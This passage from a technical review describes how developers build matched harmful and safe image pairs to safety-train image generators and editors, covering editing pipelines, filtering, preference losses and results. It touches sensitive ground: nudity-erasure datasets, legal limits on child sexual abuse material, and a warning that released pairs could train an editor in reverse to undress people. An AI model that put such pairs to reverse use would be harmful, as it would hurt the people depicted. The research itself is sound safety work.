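Offensive words became much harder to recognise, including words that were not in the training set. The choice of layers mattered. When Kumar and colleagues applied LoRA to all the corresponding attention layers of Stable Diffusion 3, the count for offensive words rose by only 0.49, compared with 3.63 for the selected layers.

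In a user study, the method reduced the share of offensive words that participants recognised from 79% to 27%, and the share of deliberately misspelled offensive words from 76% to 11%. But it also reduced the share of harmless text they could read from 83% to 55%. Kumar and colleagues present the method as preserving harmless text, yet it made about a third of the readable harmless text unreadable.

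The reason may be that the loss contains only offensive prompts. Nothing in it rewards the generator for spelling a harmless word when the user requests one, and the same layers draw both kinds of word. These image pairs were about as closely matched as pairs can be, so close matching evidently does not protect harmless requests by itself. The training set also needs harmless prompts paired with images that fit them, which AlignGuard includes.

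The fine-tuned generators also tended to make offensive words unreadable, although the training pictures showed a harmless word in their place. Perhaps this is because the training data doesn't show which harmless word should replace an offensive one that it doesn't include.

### Harm that a rewrite cannot isolate

Swapping one word doesn't work when the word is harmless on its own. Kumar and colleagues give the example of "penetrating", which is harmless in a picture about cybersecurity but can be sexual in another setting. Toxicity detectors that check only the word don't flag it. A useful pair would keep the word in both prompts and change the scene around it.

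Relation-level pairs solve part of this problem, but only when the picture shows the harmful relation. Chrabąszcz and colleagues include harmful prompts for a deliberately set forest fire and for a child who tugs on a stranger's jacket so a pickpocket can rob them. An accidental fire looks the same as arson, and children tug on jackets for many reasons. Training on pictures of these scenes could teach a generator to avoid forest fires and children tugging on jackets. When the harm is in the intention rather than the picture, a prompt filter is a better safeguard.

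Some subjects have no natural safe counterpart. The same dataset pairs a harmful prompt for a painting of enslaved West Africans harvesting rice on a South Carolina plantation with a safe prompt for a painting of people harvesting rice in a paddy field. The rewrite removes slavery from a historical scene that a museum or school would have good reason to want. The dataset also lists a historical photograph of segregated water fountains as harmful. In such cases, it would be better to decide first whether the policy should forbid the picture at all. A forged receipt poses the opposite difficulty, because a harmless version can look almost identical.

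Discarding difficult pairs, as Xue and colleagues do, keeps bad examples out of the training set but can skew it. Prompts about nudity and fights are easy to rewrite, so their pairs will tend to remain, while pairs about hate and fraud may become scarce. Developers can check for this by counting the remaining pairs in each category. A unified multimodal model can also learn from refusals in the categories where no rewrite works.

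For an instruction-based image editor, a short instruction has fewer harmless details to preserve. But the person or model writing the pair needs to see the source image first, because whether an instruction is harmful can depend on the image.

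## Making the matched images

Closely matched prompts can still produce quite different pictures. A generator given "two men fighting outside a bakery, morning light, watercolour", and then the same prompt with "talking" instead of "fighting", may produce two different bakeries and four different men. Developers can generate both pictures from their prompts and accept some unintended differences, partly redraw the harmful picture using the harmless prompt, or have an instruction-based editor remove the harmful content. The main example of each approach comes from safety work on text-to-image generators.

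### Generating both pictures from prompts

Liu and colleagues used the simplest method for AlignGuard, giving both prompts of each pair to the generator they were about to train (Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1 or SDXL). This requires no second image model. The rejected picture is also a fair sample of what the generator produces from the harmful prompt, and neither picture has artifacts from an editing tool.

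However, only the shared words in the two prompts keep the scene the same. The random noise at the start strongly influences where things appear in the picture. Starting both pictures from the same noise makes their layouts more alike, but changing a single word can alter the network's prediction at every step, and the changes add up. Liu and colleagues don't describe using the same starting noise or checking that the finished pictures match.

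Some of this mismatch should do little damage across thousands of training pairs. If the bakery is sometimes larger in the safe picture and sometimes larger in the harmful one, the differences roughly cancel out and the generator learns nothing consistent from them. But it can learn differences that always run the same way, and the cheerfulness that the rewriting instruction encourages could be one of them.

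Reusing activations, as Kumar and colleagues did, matches the images much more closely and doesn't require an editor. That suited their task because only the lettering had to change. But the men have to move to turn a fight into a conversation, and copying too much from the first picture would keep them in their fighting poses.

### Partly redrawing the harmful picture

SDEdit, a method that Chenlin Meng and colleagues published in 2021, lets the developer choose how much of the harmful picture to copy. It adds some noise to the picture, then removes the noise under the safe prompt. The noisy picture is the same mixture of picture and noise that diffusion training uses, and the developer sets the proportions by choosing a number, α. A higher α keeps more of the picture. At α = 0.9, the picture has a weight of √0.9, or about 0.95, and the noise has a weight of √0.1, or about 0.32. At α = 0.1,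 the weights are reversed. At α = 0, none of the picture remains, and SDEdit becomes ordinary generation from the safe prompt.

Noise varies randomly from point to point, so it hides small details first, such as a facial expression or the lettering on a sign, while large areas of light, dark and colour remain visible. The generator then fills in the lost detail to suit the safe prompt. A little noise preserves the street, the palette and the men's positions but may leave the raised fists too, while a lot of noise removes the fists but may also remove the original bakery.

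The right noise level therefore depends on the harm. A small cut on a cheek should vanish at a low level. Nudity is harder to remove because a large area of bare skin survives more noise. In a fight, the harm lies in the positions of the bodies, which are also part of the layout the developer wants to keep. Using one level for every category would leave harm in some pairs and destroy the scene in others.

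Yuan and colleagues used SDEdit to make the training pairs for PromptGuard, which adds a trained vector to every prompt without changing the generator's weights. They started with 789 malicious prompts, of which about 27% came from an existing research dataset, 25% from a scraper for sexual content, and 47% from GPT-4o mini. The generator produced harmful pictures from these prompts, and SDEdit turned them into safe ones. For harmless requests, Yuan and colleagues hand-picked 200 prompts from about 500 that GPT-4o had written about animals, food, people, landscapes, transport and homes. These prompts are unrelated to the scenes in the harmful pictures.

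PromptGuard describes SDEdit as changing only the unsafe regions, but the basic method redraws the whole picture. The prompt it uses for sexual images, "Fully dressed person, safe for work", makes this riskier because it doesn't describe the room, the pose or the style, so any of those details that the noise destroys are lost. This may be one reason PromptGuard's safe images kept so little of the original request in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

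Yuan and colleagues compensated by inspecting every malicious pair by hand. They discarded originals that already looked safe and confirmed that each redrawn picture had removed the harmful content but kept the layout. This is feasible for a few hundred pairs but would be a lot of work for a set the size of AlignGuard's.

### Using an instruction-based editor

An instruction-based editor receives the source picture without any added noise, so it can copy the parts that should stay the same. Kim and colleagues built the pairs for PAIR, their concept-erasure method, in four steps:

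1. Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated 1,100 pictures of each unwanted concept from short prompts, such as "A photo of a nude person" or "A painting by Van Gogh".
2. A classifier confirmed that the concept was present. For nudity, it rejected 27 of the 1,100 pictures.
3. An editor made the safe counterpart. RealEdit put clothes on nude subjects, while ICEdit replaced an artist's style with a general one or removed an object.
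4. An automatic comparison ranked the pairs by how much of the original structure remained, using SSIM for nudity and DINO similarity for styles and objects. Kim and colleagues kept the best 1,000, which meant dropping another 73 nudity pairs.

The process took about 83 minutes on one graphics processor, more than three times as long as the fine-tuning that followed. The classifier rejected few images, which shows that such blunt prompts reliably produce the concept. By comparison, classifiers flagged fewer than half of the pictures generated from CoProV2's harmful prompts. The images are probably less varied, though, since a thousand images from a few short prompts cover fewer situations than captions written for 723 concepts.

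Kim and colleagues also provide the nearest thing to a direct comparison of methods. They rebuilt the nudity pairs with other tools and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on each version. One version used Stable Diffusion's own image-to-image mode, which works like SDEdit, with a negative prompt (a text naming what the picture should not contain). These are the results:

| Source of the harmful pictures | Source of the safe pictures | Attack success rate | SSIM |
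|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | RealEdit | 2.67% | 0.751 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 2.33% | 0.752 |
| SDXL | RealEdit | 3.00% | 0.753 |
| SDXL | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 3.00% | 0.752 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Image-to-image mode with a negative prompt | 5.00% | 0.742 |

SSIM here compares the fine-tuned generator's pictures with the original generator's to measure how well training preserved the layout. Partial redrawing nearly doubled the attack success rate and preserved slightly less of the layout. The increase is much larger than the standard deviation of 0.2 points that Kim and colleagues found when they repeated the main experiment with three random seeds. The weaker pairs were still useful, since the resulting 5% attack success rate was lower than that of any of the five rival erasure methods they tested. The choice of instruction-based editor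 made little difference.

This is good evidence for using a proper editor to clothe nude figures. It covers only one category and one training method, and it doesn't include pairs generated separately from two prompts. Clothing a person is also an easy edit because the pose can stay the same. Separating two fighting men requires redrawing much of the picture, so the editor's advantage may be smaller there.

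### The direction of editing

An image editor can turn a harmful picture into a safe one, or the reverse. Kim and colleagues started from harmful pictures because they found the results more consistent than when they added the harmful concept to safe ones, though they give no figures for this.

Image editors leave traces, such as smoother textures, slightly shifted colours or a blurred patch where an object used to be. If every safe picture in a dataset has been edited and no harmful picture has, a model can tell them apart by these traces without learning to recognise the harm.

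To avoid this, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ContraSafe-VL*, edited pictures in both directions. Their dataset trains vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, rather than image generators. Each of its 10,115 pairs has one question and two versions of a picture, and the question is harmful with only one of them. For example, a question about planning an event seems innocent until it comes with a picture of an urban riot. The pairs follow the same pattern as editing requests matched on one instruction.

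Wu and colleagues had a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-235B, write the questions and discard any that were harmful without a picture. The same model then wrote an editing instruction for each picture and described the change it expected. It dropped instructions that did not fit the scene or were unlikely to change whether the request was harmful. Qwen-Image-Edit, an editor with public weights, carried out the remaining instructions. In some pairs the original is harmful and the edit is safe, and in others the reverse, so an edited picture can have either label. The remedy works fully only if every category of harm has about as many edited pictures labeled harmful as labeled safe.

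The difference in safety comes from the pictures. A model rated the requests for safety from 1 to 5, and the questions alone averaged 3.84. The average rose to 4.26 with the safe pictures and fell to 2.51 with the harmful ones. Careful pairing also helped training. When Wu and colleagues replaced one picture in each pair with a random crop of the other, the vision-language model Qwen2-VL-7B had a worse balance between safety and over-refusal after training. They did not compare editing in both directions with editing in one, so the case for using both rests on reasoning.

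Developers may struggle to find a tool that will add harmful content to pictures. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) planned to edit images both from safe to harmful and from harmful to safe for SafeEditBench, a test for models that judge whether a picture breaks a given policy. But their editor, Google's Nano Banana (Gemini 2.5 Flash Image), does not allow explicit harmful content, so they made all 62 pairs in the benchmark by editing harmful images into safe ones. One kind of edit replaces a weapon with a camera.

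The restriction may affect one of their results. Piao and colleagues used the same procedure to edit a separate set of training pictures. A guardrail trained on the edited set scored 49.4 on the benchmark, compared with 45.6 when trained on the unedited set. They conclude that the edited pairs teach a model finer distinctions, but the guardrail could also have improved by detecting traces left by the editor, since the same editor made the safe pictures for both training and testing.

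Wu and colleagues chose models with public weights because they expected proprietary ones to refuse sensitive requests. A commercial editor can still work for edits from harmful to safe. Kim and colleagues, for example, used Gemini 2.5 Flash Image to clothe nude subjects. But Yang and colleagues' tests of commercial editors showed that some refusals are likely even then. If an editor mainly refuses the worst pictures, the dataset will lack the cases that matter most.

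Training a generator on one-way edits carries a different risk, because the generator learns to imitate its targets rather than to guess a label. If all the safe targets come from one editor, the generator may reproduce that editor's style, such as smooth skin or muted colours, whenever it avoids something harmful. Kim and colleagues leave the question of biases in the edited pictures to future work. The similar results in their table are only mildly reassuring, because neither the attack success rate nor SSIM would reveal a slight change in style.

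Adding harm to safe pictures would balance the traces, but it requires an editor that will make harmful edits. A milder precaution would be to run the harmful picture through the same editor too, with a trivial instruction such as "brighten the picture slightly", so that both pictures carry similar traces.

### Removing private details

Matched images can also be made from real photographs, which often show faces, name badges or documents. *Unsafe2Safe* (Dinh and Jin, 2026) replaces such details automatically so that others can train image classifiers and similar models on the anonymised photographs. "Unsafe" here means revealing private information, but the paper's way of writing editing instructions is also useful for other kinds of harm.

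First, a vision-language model checks each photograph against a list of private attributes. Dinh and Jin accept extra false alarms at this stage to reduce the chance of missing a private attribute. The model then writes two captions for each flagged photograph, a private one that describes everything and a public one that leaves out the private details. For a photograph of a receptionist, the private caption might mention a young woman with red hair and the name on her badge, while the public caption might mention only a person at a reception desk.

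The public caption describes what to keep but not what should replace the missing details. A language model therefore invents replacements that fit the scene and writes them into an editing instruction, such as a request for an older man with glasses and a blank badge. Because the model works from the public caption, it has no private details to repeat. An image editor then receives the photograph and the instruction. The same method would suit a picture of a fight, with one text describing the street to keep and another describing what the men should do instead.

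Dinh and Jin found that editors tend to follow the instruction too strongly and overwrite parts of the picture that should stay. They added an attention module to the editor that processes the public caption and the instruction together, so that the scene description continues to influence the picture during the edit.

What counts as a good match depends on the purpose. Kim and colleagues kept the pairs with the highest SSIM, whereas Dinh and Jin treat a high SSIM as a sign of "cheating", because an editor that copies the source closely may also copy the person's identity. A developer who starts from real photographs could first replace the people with invented ones and then make closely matched pairs from the anonymised pictures.

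### Limits on harmful source pictures

All these methods need a harmful picture, and in some categories, most clearly sexual images of children, it is a crime to make or keep one. In US federal law, section 2256 of Title 18 defines child pornography to include computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from a real child, and section 2252A makes it a crime to possess them knowingly. Section 2252A offers a defence to someone who had fewer than three such images and promptly destroyed or reported them, but this would not protect someone building a dataset. The FBI stated in a public notice in March 2024 that child sexual abuse material made with generative AI is illegal. In England and Wales, the Protection of Children Act 1978 prohibits making indecent "pseudo-photographs" of children. The law was an obstacle even to testing models, and in November 2025 the UK government announced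 a change that would let authorised organisations check whether a model can produce such material.

Developers therefore cannot make matched images for this category. They can still use methods that don't need harmful images, such as filtering prompts, training a unified multimodal model to refuse in words, or changing only the text encoder, as SafeText does for nudity.

Developers also need to avoid producing illegal pictures by accident. The prompt "a photo of a nude person" does not specify an age, so a developer using such prompts should ask explicitly for adults and get legal advice beforehand on what to do if a generated person looks younger. Collecting pictures from the web carries a similar risk. In 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a huge public list of captioned web images, included links to more than a thousand images that experts had confirmed as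 child sexual abuse material.

Sexual images of identifiable adults can also be illegal. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. In England and Wales, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create such images, even if nobody publishes them. Public collections of prompts can include real names. For example, Kim and colleagues list a test prompt for an unclothed portrait of a named person, taken from a public set called I2P. Developers should therefore remove names from prompts before generating images.

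Checking the pictures can expose people to harmful content. Yuan and colleagues inspected all of their malicious pairs, and human annotators labelled SafeEditBench's pictures under five different policies. Kim and colleagues asked 50 volunteers to compare the outputs of different erasure methods, some of which might still contain nudity. The volunteers were over 18, received a warning and consented, but they were unpaid and no ethics board had approved the study. Wu and colleagues left most of the checking to other models, which exposes fewer people to the pictures but adds the models' errors to the dataset.

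Piao and colleagues say they will share their test data only on request, through Hugging Face, but elsewhere in the paper they promise a public release. Wu and colleagues offer ContraSafe-VL on GitHub, and Yuan and colleagues have put PromptGuard's data on a website.

The main danger of releasing the pairs openly is that someone could train an editor on them in reverse. A nude picture and its clothed counterpart can teach an editor to dress people, but swapping their order can teach it to undress them. Withholding the harmful pictures would prevent this, but it would also prevent outside researchers from checking how well the pairs match.

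## Checking and filtering the pairs

Generators and editors often fail to produce the pair the developer wanted. A generator may leave out the harmful part of its prompt, and an editor may ignore its instruction or redraw half the street. Developers therefore need to check each candidate pair before training on it. A pair can fail in four ways, shown here with the bakery watercolour:

| Fault | Example | Check |
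|---|---|---|
| The harmful picture is not harmful | The "fight" shows two men standing side by side | A safety classifier for that category of harm |
| The safe picture is still harmful | One man still has his fist in the other's face | The same classifier, plus a specific question about the harmful detail |
| Something else changed | The bakery has become a bank | Similarity scores, plus questions about details that should stay |
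| The text does not describe the change | The instruction mentions the man on the left, but the man on the right changed | A person or model compares the text with both pictures |

Little research on these checks comes from safety training for image generators. Most of it concerns ordinary editing, image search or safety classifiers.

### What simple checks miss

Kim and colleagues checked their harmful pictures with ImageGuard because earlier research had found that NudeNet, the usual nudity detector, had limitations on synthetic images. They also used ImageGuard to calculate their main attack success rate, so if it fails to recognise some kind of nudity, that kind will be missing from the training pairs and the test won't reveal the gap. They reduced this risk by also reporting NudeNet's results. A developer can avoid the risk by filtering with one classifier and testing with another.

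The most obvious failure is when the editor leaves the harmful picture unchanged. *UnicEdit-10M* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a dataset of about ten million ordinary edits, lists this among the main types of failure. In a safety pair, the unchanged picture is labelled as safe, so the generator learns to produce what the developer wants to remove.

Similarity scores cannot catch this fault, because they rank unchanged pictures highest. Kim and colleagues describe only a ranking of the edited pictures by SSIM or DINO similarity, with no classifier check. Their low attack success rates suggest that few edits failed in this way, but a less reliable editor could fill the dataset with unchanged pictures.

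Unwanted changes elsewhere in the picture are harder to detect. Ye and colleagues found that a common automatic score for edits was insensitive to changes outside the edited region, so they added a separate score for those. *SIA* (2026), which also concerns ordinary editing, applies several edits to each picture and uses a vision-language model to check that every wanted edit is present and every excluded edit is absent. This works because the pipeline keeps a list of the edits it could have made, but that list doesn't include an editor's accidental changes.

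*VisualErase* (2026), a concept-erasure method for text-to-image generators, limits accidental changes while making the pair. It keeps the edited pixels inside a mask and uses the original pixels everywhere else. This suits harm confined to one area, such as a weapon on a table. A mask for the bakery fight would have to cover both men and the space their arms move into, and a mask for an artist's style would have to cover the whole picture.

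### SafetyPairs

Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025), in *SafetyPairs*, check for accidental changes by asking specific questions about each edited picture. They used their pairs to test and train safety classifiers, not image generators or editors, but the same checks would work for either purpose. The process has five steps:

1. Take a harmful picture from the LlavaGuard dataset, which includes a safety policy and a written explanation of why the picture breaks it.
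2. Have GPT-4o write a short editing instruction that makes the smallest change needed to comply with the policy.
3. Have a language model write about five yes/no questions with their expected answers. Some cover facts that must stay the same, and others cover facts that must change.
4. Run the instruction through FLUX.1 Kontext four times, each with a different random seed.
5. Have GPT-4o answer the questions about each edited picture, and reject the picture if any answer is wrong. If all four pictures fail, write a new version of the instruction and try again, for up to three rounds.

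For the bakery scene, the questions might be "Is either man hitting the other?" (no), "Are the men talking?" (yes), "Are there exactly two men?" (yes), "Is there a bakery behind them?" (yes) and "Is this a watercolour?" (yes).

An automatic check using GPT-4o's answers ruled out 72% of the edits. Helbling and colleagues then inspected the rest by hand and rejected 23% of those, leaving about 22% of all the edits. Some of these came from the same harmful picture, and the final dataset had 1,510 distinct pairs.

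Helbling and colleagues' work took about three days on four A100 graphics processors, or roughly 11 minutes of processor time per pair. They edited existing pictures across nine categories of harm. Kim and colleagues needed about 5 seconds per pair on a different processor, but they removed one concept at a time from pictures made for the purpose.

The questions are about visible details because vision-language models were poor at judging safety directly. When Helbling and colleagues gave eight models the policy and asked whether each picture in the finished dataset complied, the most accurate was right 73% of the time. GPT-4o was right 63% of the time and identified only 39% of the harmful pictures. Newer models may well do better. One of the eight, LLaVA 1.5, made more mistakes on pairs that its vision encoder rated as more similar. The most similar pairs are the most useful for training,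 but they may also be the hardest to check.

The questions show whether the editor made the requested change, but not whether that change removed the harm. One of the two examples in the published prompt replaces a masked attacker's knife with a baseball bat. Its questions ask only whether the attacker is holding a knife and whether he is holding a bat, so a picture of him threatening his victim with the bat would pass. Adding "Is anyone threatening another person?" would fix this and still ask about something visible. Neither example includes a question about something that should stay the same, although the method calls for such questions.

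To test the pairs as training data, Helbling and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the features of four existing vision encoders, including CLIP and DINOv2, using only 2 to 32 pictures per class. Adding safe counterparts of the harmful pictures made the classifiers better at sorting unseen LlavaGuard pictures. The test pictures had not been through the editor, so recognising its traces could not explain the improvement, as it might for Piao and colleagues' result. But Helbling and colleagues report no comparison with unfiltered pairs, so the experiment supports using pairs but doesn't show how much the filtering contributed.

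### Correcting the text

When the text of a pair doesn't match its pictures, the pair can sometimes be saved by rewriting the text, which takes much less work than making a new picture. Ye and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter model both to reject failed edits and to rewrite the instructions for successful ones. But the rewritten text has to be accurate, and vision-language models often describe the difference between two pictures badly.

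Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *EditCaption*, had models write an editing instruction for each of 400 pairs of ordinary pictures. Human annotators then looked for critical errors, which make an instruction unusable:

| Model | Critical errors | Correct instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 51.5% | 37.0% |
| GLM-4.5V | 51.2% | 38.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 47.75% | 41.75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 42.25% | 48.75% |
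| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.0% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B after Wang and colleagues' training | 17.5% | 70.25% |

The first three are open models, and each made critical errors in more than 47% of its instructions. The models tended to confuse left and right, misdescribe changes of viewpoint, and leave out details such as colour. In a safety pair, confusing left and right could mean telling the editor to disarm the wrong person.

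To build their training data, Wang and colleagues had GLM-4.5V describe 150,000 pairs, used an automatic score to discard about a third, and had people correct the remaining 100,000 descriptions. Even after training, more than one in six of the model's instructions had a critical error, and Wang and colleagues say it is not reliable enough to build large datasets unsupervised.

Better descriptions also produced a better editor. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned an existing editor, Step1X-Edit, on a million examples. Its score on the ImgEdit benchmark rose from 3.06 to 3.36 with the faulty descriptions from the untrained Qwen3-VL-235B, and to 3.88, a gain more than twice as large, with descriptions from their trained model.

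*SuperEdit*, by Li, Gu and colleagues, gives clearer evidence because it corrected the text of a fixed set of examples. It took 40,000 examples from three ordinary editing datasets and showed GPT-4o both pictures in each pair. GPT-4o described how the overall layout, individual objects, fine details and style had changed, then condensed this into a new instruction. The 8,807 examples from MagicBrush, one of the three datasets, kept their original instructions because people had already checked them.

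They also had GPT-4o write wrong instructions that differed from the correct one in a single respect, such as the number or position of objects. During training, the editor predicts the noise ε once with the correct instruction and once with a wrong one. Writing ε₊ and ε₋ for these predictions, the extra loss is:

max(‖ε − ε₊‖² − ‖ε − ε₋‖² + m, 0)

The loss falls to zero once the error with the wrong instruction exceeds the error with the correct one by at least the margin m. This trains the editor to respond to small differences in wording. The results, as percentages of test edits that GPT-4o judged successful, were:

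| Training text | Followed the instruction | Preserved the rest | Good image quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 41% | 53% | 61% |
| Corrected instructions | 62% | 75% | 65% |
| Corrected instructions plus wrong ones | 67% | 77% | 65% |

Most of the gain came from correcting the text. Preservation improved by 22 percentage points even though the pictures stayed the same, probably because the old instructions left out some of the changes. An editor trained on incomplete instructions learns to make changes that nobody requested. GPT-4o both corrected the instructions and judged the results, which could have inflated the gains. But in a separate comparison of finished editors, its scores agreed closely with those of 15 human evaluators.

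Neither study tested safety. Rewriting the text can't repair every fault in a safety pair. For example, if the editor turned the bakery into a bank, an accurate instruction would mention the bank, but the pair would still show two differences where the developer wanted one.

### Similarity scores, second models and human reviewers

Filtering by similarity score takes the least compute, but the best score depends on the edit. Removing an artist's style changes the texture everywhere, which lowers SSIM even when the edit is good, so Kim and colleagues used SSIM only for nudity. Combining several scores may add little. In their nudity tests, SSIM and LPIPS ranked pictures almost identically, with a correlation of −0.98. The correlation is negative because SSIM rises with similarity and LPIPS falls.

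A single threshold for every category would also skew the dataset. A strict one would discard good fight pairs, which need large changes, and keep pairs in which a small cut remains. *RePair* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which makes pairs for training image-search models, avoids comparing different scenes. It generates several edited versions of a picture and keeps the one whose features are closest to the original. For safety pairs, a developer should first remove the versions that are still harmful, because otherwise a version with no changes would be kept.

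Asking a second vision-language model to confirm the first one's decision helps only if the two make different mistakes. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026) used two to filter pictures for a benchmark unrelated to safety. Their scores correlated at 0.88 with each other, but their average correlated at only 0.72 with a human evaluator's scores. The evaluator disagreed with the filter's decision on 14% of 900 examples.

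Human reviewers can catch faults that models share, and they can do some of this work before any editing. For *VETO* (2026), a study of protecting images against AI editing, two authors reviewed every source picture with its proposed instruction and kept the pair only if both approved. They rejected, for example, ambiguous instructions and pictures that lacked the detail the edit needed. Reviewing first avoids using computing time on edits that could never work.

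### How strict the checker should be

Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate pairs, of which 700 are good. An automatic checker accepts 95% of the good pairs and 20% of the bad ones. It keeps 665 good pairs and 60 bad ones, so about 8% of the final set is wrong. Making the checker stricter removes more bad pairs but also loses good ones. The following figures are illustrative:

| Good pairs accepted | Bad pairs accepted | Final set | Share wrong | Candidates needed for 1,000 final pairs |
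|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20% | 665 good, 60 bad | 8.3% | about 1,380 |
| 80% | 5% | 560 good, 15 bad | 2.6% | about 1,740 |
| 60% | 1% | 420 good, 3 bad | 0.7% | about 2,360 |

Switching from the first checker to the second cuts the share of wrong pairs by more than two-thirds but requires about a quarter more candidates. This is probably worthwhile when pictures are easy to generate. The third checker is harder to justify because it discards another 140 good pairs to remove 12 bad ones.

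An error rate of 8% is realistic even after automatic filtering. *Rethinking Composed Image Retrieval Evaluation* (2026) describes a dataset of edited pictures for image search that a vision-language model filtered twice. When people checked a random 12% sample, 8.0% of the target pictures still didn't match their descriptions.

The share of wrong pairs also depends on how often the editor succeeds. If g is the share of candidates that are good, and the checker accepts a share a of the good ones and b of the bad ones, then the share of wrong pairs in the final set is:

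(1 − g)b / (ga + (1 − g)b)

With the first checker and only 280 good pairs in 1,000, this comes to 35%. SafetyPairs shows the same effect. For every 1,000 edits, its automatic check accepted about 64 that people later rejected. At most 784 of the 1,000 edits were bad, which assumes the check rejected no good ones, so it accepted at least 8% of the bad edits. It may have been much stricter than the first checker in the table, yet 23% of what it accepted was wrong because so few of the edits were good. A more reliable editor can therefore improve the final set as much as a better checker could.

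A developer has to estimate these rates by inspecting a random sample. If 16 of 200 accepted pairs are wrong, the estimated error rate is 8%, plus or minus about four percentage points. The sample should also include rejected pairs, to estimate how many good pairs the checker discards. It needs enough pairs from each category of harm, because the error rate could be 2% for nudity and 30% for fights even if it is 8% overall.

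## Training a generator to produce the safe counterpart

Fine-tuning a generator on the checked pairs requires a loss. Kumar and colleagues kept the ordinary squared error and changed only the target. Most of the losses below also push the generator away from the harmful picture. All the evidence comes from text-to-image generators, mostly versions of Stable Diffusion that are now several years old.

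### Preference training for diffusion models

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a form of training on preference pairs. Researchers developed it for language models, and Bram Wallace and colleagues later adapted it to diffusion models. It needs a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference, and scores each output x by how much likelier the fine-tuned model makes it than the reference does:

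s(x) = β · log(p(x) / p_ref(x))

The constant β sets how much a change in likelihood counts. DPO treats σ(s(x⁺) − s(x⁻)) as the probability that a judge would choose the preferred output x⁺ over the rejected output x⁻, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. The sigmoid function, σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

A diffusion model has no quick way to calculate p(x) for a finished picture, so its error in predicting noise stands in for it. The better a network removes noise from a picture, the likelier it is to produce that picture. Let E(x) be the fine-tuned model's error on a noisy version of x, given the prompt, and E_ref(x) the reference's error. The loss becomes:

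−log σ(−β · [(E(x⁺) − E_ref(x⁺)) − (E(x⁻) − E_ref(x⁻))])

Suppose the prompt is "two men fighting outside a bakery, morning light, watercolour". The preferred picture shows the men talking, the rejected one shows the fight, and the reference has an error of 0.10 on both. Before training, the two models are identical, so the part in square brackets is zero, σ(0) is 0.5, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. Now suppose training lowers the error on the conversation to 0.09 and raises the error on the fight to 0.12. With β = 50, the number inside σ is:

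−50 × [(0.09 − 0.10) − (0.12 − 0.10)] = −50 × (−0.03) = 1.5

σ(1.5) is about 0.818, so the loss falls to about 0.201. The pull on the weights also weakens, because it is proportional to 1 − σ, which has dropped from 0.5 to 0.18. Pairs that the generator has already learned therefore count for less.

The subtraction cancels most of what the two pictures share, such as the bakery, which is why close matching matters. But it also means the generator can get worse at both pictures without the loss changing. Errors of 0.11 on the conversation and 0.14 on the fight, for example, still give a loss of 0.201. A falling DPO loss therefore doesn't guarantee image quality, which has to be tested separately.

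### AlignGuard's two terms

AlignGuard applies this loss twice to each quadruplet, first with the harmful prompt and then with the harmless one, and treats the safe picture as the preferred one both times. The second term is meant to keep the generator following prompts.

Liu and colleagues tested this design on Stable Diffusion 1.5 against several alternatives. The unsafe share is the share of pictures from harmful test prompts that either of two classifiers flagged, while FID and the CLIP score come from ordinary photo captions:

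| Preferred picture for the harmful prompt | Unsafe share | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 51% | 69.77 | 33.52 |
| Black picture | 21% | 85.38 | 31.22 |
| Harmful picture under a warning sign | 16% | 70.01 | 33.05 |
| Safe counterpart, first term only | 16% | 74.82 | 30.78 |
| Safe counterpart, both terms | 7% | 70.96 | 32.32 |

As intended, the second term improved FID and the CLIP score. It also more than halved the unsafe share, perhaps because the generator learns to avoid each harmful picture under two prompts instead of one.

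The black picture was the worst target on safety and FID. It differs completely from the harmful picture, so comparing the two doesn't show which part was harmful. The warning sign preserved ordinary pictures slightly better than the safe counterpart did, but it led to more than twice as many unsafe ones. These results are direct evidence that a matched safe picture makes a better target than a black one, at least in preference training.

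### One LoRA per category

Liu and colleagues got worse results as they trained on more concepts together. They suspected that judging context, as with knives in kitchens, was too hard across so many concepts, so they gave each category of harm its own LoRA, or "expert".

Loading seven expert LoRAs at once can make them interfere with each other, so a procedure called Co-Merge combines them into one. Each LoRA contains many small units, which correspond by position across the LoRAs. Co-Merge runs 100 harmful prompts through the generator with each expert in turn and records, for each prompt, which expert's unit responds most strongly at each position. The merged LoRA takes each unit from the expert that responded most strongly on the most prompts. For example, if the violence expert has the strongest response at one position for 40 prompts and no other expert does for more than 25, the violence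 expert supplies that unit.

The merged LoRA had an unsafe share of 7%, compared with about 20% for a single LoRA trained on all categories together. It also beat every expert in that expert's own category. On hate prompts, for example, its unsafe share was 6%, while the hate expert's was 11%. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the experts learned different things.

Another possibility is that the merged LoRA changes the generator more than any one expert does, because Co-Merge picks the strongest response at each position. Consistent with this, raising the LoRA rank from 4 to 16 cut the unsafe share to 3% but worsened FID to 77.67 and the CLIP score to 30.99. Averaging the experts' weights gave an unsafe share of 14% and left FID and the CLIP score almost the same as in the original generator, as a weaker change would.

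The experts were also less specialised than their names suggest. With the hate expert, 11% of sexual prompts still produced unsafe images, compared with 16% with the sexual expert. Liu and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the categories, because blood appears in several of them and hateful captions can contain sexual slurs. All seven experts also trained on the same kind of very positive rewrite, so each may have learned to make pictures more cheerful in general.

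Splitting the data by category doesn't fully solve the knife problem either, because the merged LoRA affects every prompt. Liu and colleagues tested ordinary photo captions but did not separately test harmless prompts built around the 723 keywords, such as a cook holding a knife.

### AlignGuard's results

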